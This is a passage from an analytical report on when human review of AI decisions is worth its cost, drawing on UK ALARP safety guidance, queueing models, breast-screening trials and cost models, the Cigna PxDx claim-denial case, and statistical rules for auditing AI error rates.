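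For the low-risk requests, leaving wrongful overrides aside, *B* is £3.56. Suppose the service believes that 2% of uncorrected errors kill someone but the true figure is 8%, so that *b* = 4. A review is then really worth £14.22, more than its £12 cost. The service would skip these reviews with *k* = 1, and society would lose £2 million a year, but it would carry them out with *k* = 4.

If the service's estimate was right, a factor of 4 makes it spend £10.8 million to prevent £3.2 million of harm, and society loses £7.6 million. In this example, applying the factor unnecessarily costs society more than leaving it out when it is needed. That result depends on the figures, and a regulator who thinks serious underestimates are common may still prefer the higher factor.

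A single factor also works only if the operator underestimates the harm equally in every group. If its estimates are good for high-risk cases, which reviewers see, and poor for low-risk cases, which nobody checks, a factor large enough for the second group is too large for the first. Some mistakes call for a factor below 1. For example, an operator that believes its reviewers catch 40% of errors when they catch 20% estimates the benefit of review at twice its true value.

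Geistfeld (2001), a legal scholar, defends extra weight for safety on grounds of fairness. He argues that ordinary cost-benefit rules in negligence law undercompensate people for certain deadly risks that others impose on them without their consent. He therefore proposes a duty of care that gives safety more weight than economic interests. On this argument, *k* could exceed 1 even if every estimate were accurate. The argument would be weaker where a customer knowingly bought a cheaper service without review. If wrongful overrides outnumber corrections among the low-risk requests, the extra weight would count against reviewing them.

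### The cost of waiting

If a decision cannot take effect until someone has reviewed it, patients wait. Under HSE's accounting, the money the operator loses through slower work adds to *c*. Any harm to patients from waiting reduces the benefit of the review, so *k* multiplies that harm too.

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result from queueing theory:

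average wait = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + *v*) / 2] × average time per case.

Here ρ is the share of time that reviewers are busy, and *v* measures how much the time per case varies. If a review takes 10 minutes on average and *v* is 1, the average wait is 10 minutes when reviewers are busy half the time, 90 minutes when they are busy 90% of the time and 190 minutes at 95%.

Giving reviewers idle time may make a review worthwhile by shortening the wait. Suppose that every 10 minutes of waiting adds 1 in a million to a patient's risk of death, which is worth £2 at a VSL of £2 million. If reviewers of the riskiest tenth are busy 95% of the time, waiting costs £38 a patient and the net benefit of a review falls from £44 to £6, so the £12 review no longer passes at *k* = 1. With almost twice as many reviewers, each busy half the time, a review would cost about £23, but waiting would cost only £2 and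 the net benefit would be £42, so the review would pass.

Bartolucci and Vivo show that congestion also changes what reviewers do. Each minute spent on one case delays every case behind it, so a sensible reviewer with a long queue checks fewer cases and spends less time on each. In their model, the reviewer checks a case only if its chance of error exceeds

θ / (κ × *K*),

where θ is the cost of delaying the queue, κ is the reviewer's skill and *K* is the loss from a missed error. In one of their calculations, risky cases became more common while the size of the team stayed the same. The threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore let more doubtful cases through at the time when there were more of them.

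Review can also shorten queues, because missed errors often come back as complaints and corrections. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that works by hand with one that checks AI drafts and has to repair the errors it misses. The second team averaged 0.85 hours per task, compared with 1 hour for the manual team. However, a few tasks took far longer than the rest, and waits were shorter only when the work would have kept the manual team busy more than about 76% of the time. An operator should therefore include repair work when it calculates the costs and savings of review.

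### Should the rule set a rate, a budget or an outcome?

A regulator could require the health service to review 10% of requests, to spend £1.2 million a year on review, or to keep the number of errors below a limit. In the example, the first two requirements are equivalent if every review costs £12. Neither guarantees much protection unless the rule also determines which requests the reviewers see.

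| Requests that make up the reviewed 10% | Errors corrected | Errors created | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The riskiest | 120 | 10 | 2.2 fewer |
| A random selection | 20 | 10 | 0.2 fewer |
| A selection from the low-risk group | 9 | 10 | 0.02 more |

An operator that wanted to save time might meet a required rate by reviewing mostly low-risk requests, where reviews are probably quickest. The requirement should therefore specify which requests to review, such as every one with a chance of error above 1 in 1,000, the threshold in the example at *k* = 1. It should also include a random sample of the others, in case the confidence scores are wrong. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends such random audits because an AI system tends to repeat the same error across many cases, and nobody would notice it in cases that reviewers never see.

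An inspector can easily verify a review rate. But if the service must reach it without more staff, its reviewers will have to hurry, and the detection rate will fall. A required budget lets the service do fewer, more careful reviews. Suppose the riskiest 50,000 requests contain 250 of the errors, and that spending £24 on a review instead of £12 raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%. Then £1.2 million would correct 150 errors instead of 120. But the service could meet a budget by overpaying for review software, and an operator that found a cheaper way to catch the same errors would still have to spend the rest of the money.

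An outcome rule leaves the method to the operator. The American food-benefit programme will have one from October 2027, when states where wrong payments amount to 6% or more of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of those benefits. In the simulations in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, most of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% could get below it either by checking the cases that a statistical model rated as risky or by combining those ratings with AI flags that point staff to specific discrepancies. Using the ratings alone typically cost about seven times as much as using both. A required review rate would give a state much less reason to look for the cheaper method.

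The saving depends on the assumption that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary check and corrects errors more often. In the same simulations, the District of Columbia would have had to eliminate 57% of its payment errors by value to meet the target, but the combined method eliminated only 55%. A fixed target might therefore be impossible for an operator to meet, whereas the ALARP test would require only what is reasonably practicable.

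Operators can also meet an outcome rule in unintended ways. The food-benefit error rate comes from a sample of households that receive benefits, so it leaves out households that a state has wrongly refused. A state could lower its measured error rate by refusing complicated cases. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme to avoid the new charges.

The regulator must also choose between a limit on the error rate and a limit on the total number of errors. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its rate of harmful approvals while AI triples the number of applications it receives. The number of harmful approvals still rises by half. A patient cares about the rate because it determines the risk from one decision, but a regulator responsible for the whole population has reason to watch the total as well.

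Deaths are too rare to serve as the measured outcome. Without review, the health service's 500 errors would cause 10 deaths a year on average, and reviewing the riskiest tenth would reduce this to 7.8. But a service with no review would have seven deaths or fewer in about one year out of five by chance alone, and could look as if it had done the review. Errors are common enough to measure, since the same review would reduce them from 500 to 390, a larger fall than chance would plausibly produce. However, finding them requires audits.

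Lawmakers could also make operators pay for harm and let them decide how much to review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) proposes liability rules to deal with the external costs of unchecked AI output, backed by compulsory insurance or capital requirements in proportion to the possible harm. If the health service had to pay £2 million for every death its AI system caused, it would review only the riskiest tenth, the same result as the formula gives with *k* = 1. However, this works only if someone can trace a death to the AI system's error. Catalini and colleagues accept that insurers could not price the risk without standard incident reports and records of what the AI system did, and that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest harms.

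A limit on errors is the best of these rules for an operator that can measure them, because it rewards accurate AI, careful reviewers and good sorting. Many operators cannot yet measure their errors reliably, so a regulator could require them to review a minimum rate of cases above a stated risk. An operator could depart from that rate by proving, through random audits, that another arrangement leaves no more errors. This would follow the logic of section 40 of the 1974 Act, which puts the burden of proof on the duty-holder.

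## What does the calculation show for real AI decisions?

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI for which researchers have measured most of the formula's inputs. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the woman often develops symptoms before her next scan, which reveals the mistake. In Sweden and Britain, two radiologists also normally read each scan, so researchers can compare this with having AI do some of the reading and work out what each human reader adds.

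### The Swedish screening trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly divided about 106,000 Swedish women into two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system first scored each scan for risk. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Every scan had at least one human reader, so MASAI compared different amounts of human reading and did not test removing it entirely.

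The full results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of cancers found at screening comes from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
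| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group, which implies that only about one scan in nine had a second reader.

Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result met that criterion.

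The benefit is smaller than the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% suggests. Per 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only 0.21 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers may have been caught a round earlier, which can save lives. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment.

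MASAI did not measure deaths, which is the largest gap for calculating a cost per death averted. It also tested the AI's sorting of scans and its help with spotting cancers together, so the results do not show what the second radiologist contributed to the high-risk scans.

Danish records from 2014 to 2018 give a better idea of that contribution. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader found 63.7% of cancers, and two readers with an arbitrator for disagreements found 73.9%. The extra reading recovered about 28% of the cancers the first reader missed, without adding false alarms. Those readers were backing up another person, and they might do better or worse with an AI system, depending on whether it misses the same cancers as they do.

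### What does a human reader buy?

Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used a British model to simulate 100,000 women from their first invitation to breast screening at age 50 until death. They took the accuracy of AI from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that compared different combinations of human and AI readers. They assumed that one human reading costs £25.11 and that the AI system costs £5.91 a scan. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health.

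| Who reads the scan | Lifetime cost per woman, compared with two radiologists | QALYs gained per 100,000 women | Cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | – | – | 1,545 |
| AI alone | £160 less | 9 | 1,535 |
| One radiologist and AI | £31 less | 19 | 1,506 |
| Two radiologists and AI | £73 more | 23 | 1,491 |

Suppose a screening service already uses the AI system and must decide whether to keep one radiologist beside it. The cost per death averted is

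(£159.55 − £31.07) × 100,000 / (1,535 − 1,506) ≈ £443,000.

The radiologist also adds about 10 QALYs, at about £1.3 million each. Keeping a second radiologist would cost about £692,000 per death averted and £2.6 million per QALY.

The two measures lead to opposite decisions. With a British VSL of a little over £2 million, the service should pay for both radiologists even if *k* = 1. But Hill and Roadevin judge the options by QALYs, at the health service's guideline of £20,000 per QALY. By that measure even one radiologist costs 64 times too much, and they conclude that AI alone is the best value.

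The measures diverge because the model counts each averted death as only about a third of a QALY. It discounts future health by 3.5% a year, so a healthy year 30 years from now counts as 0.36 of a QALY. It also subtracts the quality of life that women lose to treatment and false alarms. A VSL gives every death the same value. Discounting the deaths would narrow the gap only slightly. If they were 25 years away on average, the first radiologist would cost about £1.05 million per death averted, still half the VSL.

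The £1.3 million figure is uncertain. The model's 95% interval for AI alone runs from 77 QALYs lost to 94 gained per 100,000 women, which is much wider than the estimated gain of 10 QALYs from keeping one radiologist. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas in the model it finds nearly 2% more at screening. If AI alone would lose 77 QALYs, keeping one radiologist would gain 96 QALYs at about £134,000 each.

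The price of a reading, £25.11, also looks high. Hill and Roadevin use an average radiologist's salary of £113,962, or about £71 an hour for 1,600 hours a year. At that rate, £25.11 pays for 21 minutes. At Linköping University Hospital in Sweden, radiologists read the scans of 29 women an hour, or about two minutes each. The £25.11 also allows for workload, temporary staff and disagreements between readers, but these would have to be very expensive to explain a tenfold difference.

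If a reading cost £2.50 and accounted for the whole difference in cost between the two options, one radiologist would cost about £128,000 per QALY, which is still too much. If we also used the pessimistic estimate for AI alone, the cost would fall to about £13,000 per QALY and the radiologist would pass. A service should establish the cost of a reading and the accuracy of AI before it lets AI read scans alone. EDITH, a British trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, should help measure that accuracy.

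### A Swedish estimate hundreds of times lower

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. They assumed that, as in Linköping, a second radiologist reads only the 30% of scans with the highest AI scores, and they used the hospital's cost of €2.70 a reading. Compared with having one radiologist read every scan, this adds about €9,000 to screening costs and gains 2 QALYs, or about €4,500 per QALY. When cancer treatment costs are included, the second radiologist saves money.

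The price of a reading explains part of the difference from the British result, and so does targeting, because the second radiologist sees only the riskiest scans. But most of the difference comes from the health gain, which is about 50 times larger per woman than Hill and Roadevin's estimate for a second radiologist.

MASAI's full results, published after the Swedish model, suggest that this estimated gain is too large. Lyth and colleagues assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings. In their model, AI support therefore cuts the number of cancers that appear between screenings by about half, whereas MASAI found a cut of 12%. If the second radiologist's benefit shrinks in the same proportion, the cost rises to about €18,000 per QALY, still well below the €50,000 that Lyth and colleagues use as the threshold for value for money.

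The model also implies that having one radiologist read the lower-risk 70% of scans costs about €5,800 per QALY, hardly more than adding a second radiologist for the riskiest 30%. The similarity is suspicious because low-scoring scans contain few cancers. Lyth and colleagues reduced detection by the same percentage across all scans and did not estimate how many cancers AI would miss among the low-scoring ones. The calculation therefore cannot show whether a hospital should stop having radiologists read those scans.

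False alarms can cost more than the reading itself. Calling a woman back for more tests costs Linköping €371, as much as 137 readings. If a second radiologist raised the share of women called back, an increase of less than one percentage point would be enough to double the cost of the extra reading. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, the rate of false alarms affected the results more than any other input.

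AI support saves little money where radiologists are this fast. In Lyth and colleagues' model, it saves €20,703 on human reading over the women's lifetimes, but the AI licence costs €20,840. At the British price of a reading, however, MASAI's 44.2% cut in readings would save about £22 a scan, far more than the £5.91 the AI system costs.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The claims system at Cigna, an American insurer, shows what happens to the calculation when reviewers catch almost nothing. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software, PxDx, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. PxDx was simpler than most AI systems, but the doctors had the same job as any reviewer of an automated decision.

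Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed the rejections in batches without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one said. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and that patients have already had the treatment when Cigna decides whether to pay.

According to ProPublica, the review rate for these rejections was 100%. Nobody measured the detection rate, but a doctor who does not open the file cannot notice that it contradicts the software. If the detection rate was zero, the review had no benefit at any value of *k*. Many states already required a company doctor to review such rejections, so a rule on review rates alone would have given patients no extra protection.

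Doctors spent about 100 hours on the 300,000 rejections. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months' work for about 150 doctors.

That would have been worthwhile only if enough of the rejections were wrong. Suppose a proper review costs $200, in line with former executives' estimate of a few hundred dollars, and a wrong rejection costs the patient $350, the price of one blood test that Cigna refused to cover. Even if reviewers caught every error, more than 57% of rejections would have to be wrong for review to be worthwhile at *k* = 1, or 19% at *k* = 3.

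Appeals give a rough indication of the error rate. ProPublica reported that in another Cigna programme, which covered requests for treatment under Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about a fifth of refusals and won about 80% of those appeals, so about 16% of refusals were overturned. The true error rate could be much higher, since most patients never appealed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx rejection.

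Paying claims would have been a cheaper way for Cigna to avoid wrong rejections than reviewing them properly. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected this to result in 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Reviewing each refusal properly, at $200 a review, would have cost $3.6 million, more than the saving. If the law had required those reviews, Cigna would probably have kept paying the claims.

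### What courts and states have done since

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 over its use of an algorithm to deny health claims. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the algorithm. Drozd held that the plan's wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

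The ruling concerned whether the patients had a plausible claim, and Drozd has not decided whether Cigna broke the law. He dismissed the claims of three patients whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. In August 2026, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is proceeding in Connecticut.

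Some states now regulate how the doctor reviews a claim. Since 1 July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation (Arizona Legislature, 2025). Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires AI systems to take account of the individual patient's data (RISE, *AI health insurance laws*). An Oklahoma bill is weaker. It requires a qualified person to review each decision but does not stop that person from relying on the AI's output (Mondaq).

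Arizona's wording would rule out batch signing, and an inspector could enforce it by checking whether doctors opened the files. That check would not show whether a doctor who spends ten minutes on a file catches its errors. Utah will require insurers to publish their approval and denial rates from January 2027, but those rates will not show how many denials are wrong.

### Reviewers outside medicine

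Reviewers can also fail when they do look at the case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made decisions with advice from an AI system. Those advised by a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those advised by one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that published the findings, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

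A hiring experiment supports the same conclusion. The 90% figure in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* implies a detection rate of at most 10%, even if every departure from the AI's advice corrected a biased recommendation.

A low detection rate is unsurprising here because a recruiter who sees one application at a time may find each rejection reasonable, while the bias shows up only across hundreds of them. An employer would probably reduce discrimination more by testing the AI system's results for whole groups of applicants than by paying another recruiter to check each one.

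Reviewers can also make a safe decision dangerous. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past without crashing while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the American transport safety investigator. The error is like a wrongful override because the car would have stayed stopped without the answer. One incident is not enough to estimate an error rate. Waymo would have to count how often its staff answer such questions wrongly.

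### Review beside other life-saving spending

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), the classic comparison of life-saving measures, collected published American estimates for 587 of them. Their costs ranged from net savings to more than $10 billion per year of life saved. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, and the paper's figures are not adjusted for quality of life, so only large differences from the newer estimates mean much.

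| Measure | Cost per year of life or QALY | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| Median medical measure | $19,000 | 1993 |
| Median injury-prevention measure | $48,000 | 1993 |
| Median control on toxic substances | $2.8 million | 1993 |
| Second radiologist for the riskiest 30% of scans, Sweden | €4,500, or about €18,000 after MASAI | 2023 |
| One radiologist beside AI, Britain | £1.3 million | 2023 |
| Second radiologist beside AI, Britain | £2.6 million | 2023 |

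Targeted reading in Sweden is cheap even by the standards of medical care. On Hill and Roadevin's figures, reading every scan in Britain costs far more than most medical care but is in the same range as many controls on toxic substances. A radiologist costs £443,000 per death averted, a small fraction of the £14 million that British Rail estimated for Automatic Train Protection in 1994.

For a health service with a fixed budget, the comparison with other medical care matters most. Keeping one radiologist beside the AI costs £12.8 million per 100,000 women. At £20,000 per QALY, the same money would buy about 640 QALYs elsewhere, compared with 10 from the radiologist. Even if the radiologist adds 96, the money would still buy more QALYs elsewhere unless readings cost much less than the model assumes.

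### The missing inputs

The cost of a review is usually the easiest input to obtain, yet estimates for reading a breast scan differ tenfold. Error and detection rates are harder to obtain because someone has to establish the right answer independently. Screening services can check their decisions by waiting for cancers to appear. An insurer learns of a wrong rejection only if the patient appeals, and an employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Operators also seldom know how often their reviewers change correct decisions to wrong ones, or how often an error leads to a death, which even the MASAI trial could not show.

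Where errors are common, a random audit can fill much of the gap cheaply. A proper review of 400 randomly chosen PxDx rejections, at $200 each, would cost $80,000 and measure the error rate to within about five percentage points. If the company's doctors did not know which cases were in the audit, the auditors could also see how many of the errors those doctors caught.

Finding rare errors requires much larger samples. In the earlier example of a health service whose AI system makes one error in 2,000 requests, a sample of 400 would probably contain no errors. To find about 20, auditors would have to check 40,000 requests. At £12 each, that would cost £480,000, or 40% of what the service spends on reviewing the riskiest tenth of requests. The auditors would also need to be far more accurate than reviewers who miss 60% of errors.

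## When may an operator remove reviewers it already has?

Suppose the health service in the worked example already pays people to read all 1,000,000 of its requests for urgent care. It wants to keep reviewers for only the riskiest tenth and save the £10.8 million a year it spends on reviewing the rest. Reviewing those lower-risk requests costs £6.75 million per death averted, so a service that had never reviewed them could refuse to start, even with a disproportion factor of 3.

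Two rules in British safety guidance make it harder for an operator to remove reviewers. An operator may not use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice. Regulators also resist reverse ALARP, the argument that an operator may remove an existing safety measure because the money saved outweighs the added risk.

### The two rules and their exceptions

HSE's cost-benefit checklist lets an operator depart from good practice only if the alternative is "demonstrated unequivocally to be at least as effective". ONR asks for an alternative that is "demonstrably equivalent or better". An operator can therefore replace a safeguard with one that works at least as well, but cannot drop it merely because it is expensive. For example, reviewers who catch 40% of the 200 errors in the low-risk requests leave 120 uncorrected. The operator could remove those reviewers if a new AI system made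 only 100 errors on the same requests.

It is hard to demonstrate anything "unequivocally". The Swedish MASAI trial had good results for AI-supported breast screening, but they did not rule out an 18% rise in cancers that appear between screenings. An inspector who took "unequivocally" literally could find that evidence insufficient and refuse to let a British screening service drop most of its second readings.

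The usual reverse ALARP argument concerns old equipment. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) describes an offshore operator whose safety device has stopped working on an installation with a short life left. The operator argues that the cost of restoring the device is grossly disproportionate to the remaining benefit. Oil & Gas UK rejects this because, in its view, the fact that the operator once installed the device means that repairing it must be good practice. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* also lists reverse ALARP as a pitfall.

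The rule has exceptions for when the risk has changed. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of major hazards, allows operators to relax controls in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when far fewer people are at risk than before. Oil & Gas UK also accepts removing a control once the hazard has gone. A hospital might be allowed to remove reviewers if it stopped using its AI system for suspected cancers, because a wrong grade could then no longer delay cancer treatment.

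HSE's general principles are milder. They let duty-holders relax controls in response to "changed circumstances" as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. The hospital could not justify relaxing its checks by pointing to a budget cut, because HSE ignores ability to pay. Promising to suspend checks only for a busy winter would not help either. ONR, at least, does not generally accept a temporary increase in risk just because it will be short.

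None of this guidance is law. HSE (2025) is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and now calls the old versions historical. It does not intend to change the principles behind the three bands of risk. ONR acknowledges that good practice has no legal basis, but expects a court to find the regulator's view persuasive. A judge could accept a cost-benefit argument that an inspector had refused. But the operator would have to prove its case, and a prosecutor would ask why a safeguard that was practicable last year no longer is.

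The ordinary ALARP calculation already favours keeping physical equipment once it is installed. After a railway has paid for a signalling system, keeping it costs only the maintenance. Human review has no such protection, because nearly all of its cost is wages, which the operator must pay every year. Whether an operator may remove reviewers therefore depends more on the two rules than whether it may remove a machine guard.

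### Is human review good practice for AI decisions?

The ban on using cost-benefit analysis protects reviewers only if human review counts as relevant good practice. Under the criteria in HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), good practice should make the most of measures that eliminate a hazard or control it physically, and rely as little as possible on procedural controls, which work only if people carry them out properly. Human review is a procedural control, so this counts against it.

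ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank first, and a court will convict a duty-holder who ignored one unless the duty-holder proves that it complied with the law in another way. Regulators' published guidance ranks second, followed by other written sources such as technical standards, and then unwritten industry custom. No approved code deals with human review of AI decisions, so the case for such review depends on weaker sources and on separate legislation.

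A statute that requires review is stronger than any good practice, because a cost-benefit analysis cannot override it. But few statutes require routine review. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no general rate of review, though it does require two people to confirm a biometric match, so an operator could not remove either of them. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The health service could meet this requirement by reviewing only the decisions that patients contest.

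American federal guidance allows similar discretion. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires agencies to provide suitable human oversight for "high-impact" AI, roughly the systems whose outputs largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety. It also requires testing, monitoring and a route of appeal. It sets no review rate, and agencies may waive a requirement for a particular system if complying would increase the overall risk. A British inspector could treat the memorandum as evidence of what careful organisations do, but it would not determine how many requests the health service must read.

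The best candidate for relevant good practice is the professional custom of having two radiologists read each breast scan. However, this custom developed to catch the mistakes of a human first reader. Whether it is relevant when an AI system does one of the readings depends on whether the remaining radiologist would catch the AI system's mistakes, and few screening services have measured that.

The safety regulators have said little about review specifically. HSE says existing law applies to AI, so an operator must assess any AI system that affects health and safety and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025) mentions a 2023 "sandbox" in which ONR and the Environment Agency examined two possible uses of AI in the nuclear industry. In September 2025, ONR won funding for another, on using AI to help deploy new reactors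 and categorise waste. A sandbox lets companies and regulators test an idea without a formal application, so its results are far from a settled standard.

ONR's research on peer checks, a much older kind of human review, may be more useful. Nuclear plants routinely use these checks, in which one worker checks another's safety task. If a company claims that they make a task more reliable, ONR says good practice requires it to support the claim with evidence about the task and what affects people's performance in it. By the same standard, Cigna's batch signing would not count as good practice merely because a doctor was involved.

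Human review therefore qualifies in a few places, such as breast screening, but not yet for AI decisions in general. Oil & Gas UK's reasoning goes too far, because it would protect any safeguard that an operator had ever installed. Good practice need only be good enough to meet the legal duty, so a hospital that once, out of caution, paid two nurses to read every letter should be able to go back to one, provided it can show that the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable.

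### Does good practice only ever get stricter?

Critics object that once one operator adds a safeguard and others copy it, the regulator comes to expect it and nobody can remove it. HSE expects standards to rise when new technology makes better protection affordable, but its guidance gives few ways to lower them. According to ONR's summary in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the central finding of Fingleton's taskforce was that regulation had become more "process-heavy" than the risks warranted. ONR admitted in its letter to the taskforce that an independent review of its culture had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

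The ratchet can also keep out new methods. *The Regulatory Challenges Of Licensing Innovation In The UK Nuclear Industry* (Boydon, Hewish and Lawler, 2022) describes a "Catch-22" for new reactor designs. ONR told at least one developer that its design lacked relevant operating experience, test data and evidence of good practice, but a developer cannot gain operating experience with a reactor that nobody has built.

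AI operators can collect evidence before removing a safeguard more easily than reactor designers can. The health service can record what its AI system would have decided while people still review every request. A more serious problem for AI is that the ratchet may discourage trials. A hospital that doubts whether human review is worthwhile might try it for a year, but not if it expects an inspector to make it keep the reviewers afterwards.

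ONR has tried to loosen the ratchet. In February 2026 it had a new policy team to correct misunderstandings about good practice, according to its *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). It also endorsed a government document, *Ways of Working*, which accepts that there may be several valid ways to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. On 30 September it published a policy called *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*. The announcement, reprinted alongside Wangmo's article, emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on approved codes, guidance, international sources and industries other than nuclear.

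The policy makes it easier to replace a safeguard than to drop one. ONR's guidance from October 2025 already let companies choose another approach if it reduced risk by an equivalent amount, and the September announcement stresses that the required standard of safety is unchanged. A nuclear company could use the policy to argue for replacing a second human reader with automated cross-checks, but it would gain little if it simply wanted fewer checks. The policy covers only the nuclear industry, so HSE's inspectors do not have to follow it at the hospital.

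Defenders of the ratchet reply that an operator's own estimate is weak grounds for removing a safeguard. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE expects controls to meet authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". Its guidance for major hazards warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the health service's low-risk requests contained ten times as many errors as it believed, ending review would lead to 16 deaths a year instead of 1.6. The service would also have an incentive to estimate low, because a low figure would save it £10.8 million.

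Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, goes further and argues that, given the limits of predictive methods, only a well-reasoned argument can make a legally sound case. That may be true for a chemical plant that has never exploded, but AI decisions are far more frequent, and an operator can check thousands of them. Miller's point is therefore a good reason to reject an untested estimate, but a weaker reason to reject a measured error rate.

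HSE also expects operators to adopt new technology unless they can show unequivocally that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If an AI system made fewer mistakes alone than with reviewers, as Agarwal and colleagues predicted for fact-checking, this expectation would favour removing the reviewers.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose the service checks *n* low-risk requests and finds no errors. If the AI system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

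(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*np*</sup>,

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean cases, the service can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The error rate must be low enough that review is no longer worth its cost. In the worked example, the break-even error rate at *k* = 1 is 0.00075, or 1 in 1,333. Setting 3/*n* equal to 0.00075 gives *n* = 4,000. This assumes that the people checking the test cases catch every error. If they catch only 40%, finding no errors is weaker evidence, and the service needs 4,000 / 0.4 = 10,000 cases.

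| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 1 in 1,333 | 1 in 13,333 |
| Clean cases needed with a perfect checker | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Clean cases needed with a checker who catches 40% of errors | 10,000 | 100,000 |

For risks close to the broadly acceptable band, HSE's guidance for major hazards suggests a disproportion factor of at least 1 and possibly 2. If the low-risk requests have an error rate of 1 in 4,500, each carries a risk of death of about 4 in a million. A factor of 2 would be reasonable for a patient who makes one request a year, and the service would then need 8,000 error-free cases with a perfect checker.

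A large service can collect this evidence quickly. With 900,000 low-risk requests a year, it receives 10,000 about every four days, and checking that many costs £120,000. The hospital with 10,000 referral letters a year would need a year, or ten years at *k* = 10. Hospitals using the same AI system could pool their results if their patients and referral letters were similar.

Even a system that is good enough will often make an error during the test. At an error rate of 1 in 4,500, there is a 59% chance of at least one error in 4,000 requests. If a perfect checker finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the service needs about 6,300 cases at *k* = 1. The service should decide in advance how many cases to test and how many errors to accept, because adding cases until the result looks good makes it more likely to pass by luck.

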